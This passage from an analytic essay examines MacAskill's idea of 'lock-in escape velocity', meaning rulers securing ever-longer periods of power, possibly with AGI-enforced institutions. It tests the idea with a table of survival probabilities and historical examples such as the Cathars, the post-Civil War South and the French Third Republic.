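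Past periods of strong defence have all ended, as the age of castles did. MacAskill accepts this but argues that no new weapon would appear after technological maturity, so whatever balance existed then could last. The argument is logical, but it depends on defence being stronger than attack at that point, which nobody can know now. It also leaves persuasion and internal conflict as possible sources of change.

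Hanson objects on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. His objection counts against a regime lasting forever, but one that lasted a billion years would be settled by any political standard.

### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill's other argument does not depend on change stopping by itself. Suppose the leaders of a world government can very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to secure the next 20, then those 20 to secure the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks leaders may already be able to reach it, before anyone has built a constitution that AGI could enforce.

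The argument depends on how the risk changes as the periods grow longer.

| Assumption about risk | Chance of surviving the first three periods (70 years) | Chance of surviving ten periods (10,230 years) |
|---|---|---|
| A fatal shock comes every 20 years on average | 3% | Practically zero |
| Each period has a 10% risk, however long it is | 73% | 35% |
| The risk starts at 10% and halves each period | 83% | 81% |

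If the leaders cannot reduce the frequency of fatal shocks, longer periods do not help them. If every period has the same risk, their rule can last for thousands of years but will almost certainly end eventually. They have a good chance of never losing power only if the risk keeps shrinking fast enough.

As evidence that people would try, MacAskill lists rulers who crushed their opponents. One was Pope Innocent III, whose crusade of 1209–1229 killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of a Christian sect in southern France. Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350, but less than two centuries later the Catholic Church faced the Reformation, which it could not crush. Eliminating one rival may therefore do little to stop the next.

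Measures that secure power can also create new enemies, as El Salvador's land policies did. MacAskill would reply that future leaders could have superintelligent advisers to warn them of such mistakes. He is not certain that any of this will happen, and he estimates that events this century will remove only about a third of the variance in how good or bad the long-term future will be.

### Stable rules and stable rulers

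A group can keep power for a long time while the rules change, and rules can last while power changes hands.

| | The same group keeps power | Power changes hands |
|---|---|---|
| **The rules last** | Venice's leading clans | American presidential elections |
| **The rules change** | Southern planters after slavery | Russia in 1917 |

In *The Persistence and Change of Institutions in the Americas*, Acemoglu and Robinson use the American South to explain how economic institutions can persist when political ones change. The Civil War ended slavery, and Black men gained the vote. But planters kept most of their land, and southern states later used poll taxes and literacy tests to take the vote away. Low-paid plantation labour survived well into the twentieth century.

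Lock-in escape velocity begins with rulers who hold on to power, which may require them to change the rules. In 2020, for example, Russia amended its constitution so that Vladimir Putin could remain president until 2036. MacAskill cares more about whether values persist than about particular people or regimes. He suggests that the American founders' influence may prove permanent if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds liberal principles into institutions that AGI enforces. Those principles have lasted about 250 years in a modified form, under presidents from rival parties.

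Rules that allow frequent changes of government may survive constant shocks better, because voters or parliaments can blame the government and keep the constitution. The Third Republic, the longest-lasting of the French regimes, had about a hundred cabinets in its 70 years. This flexibility did not save the republic after the defeat of 1940, and it would be little help against a government that had already secured its own power.
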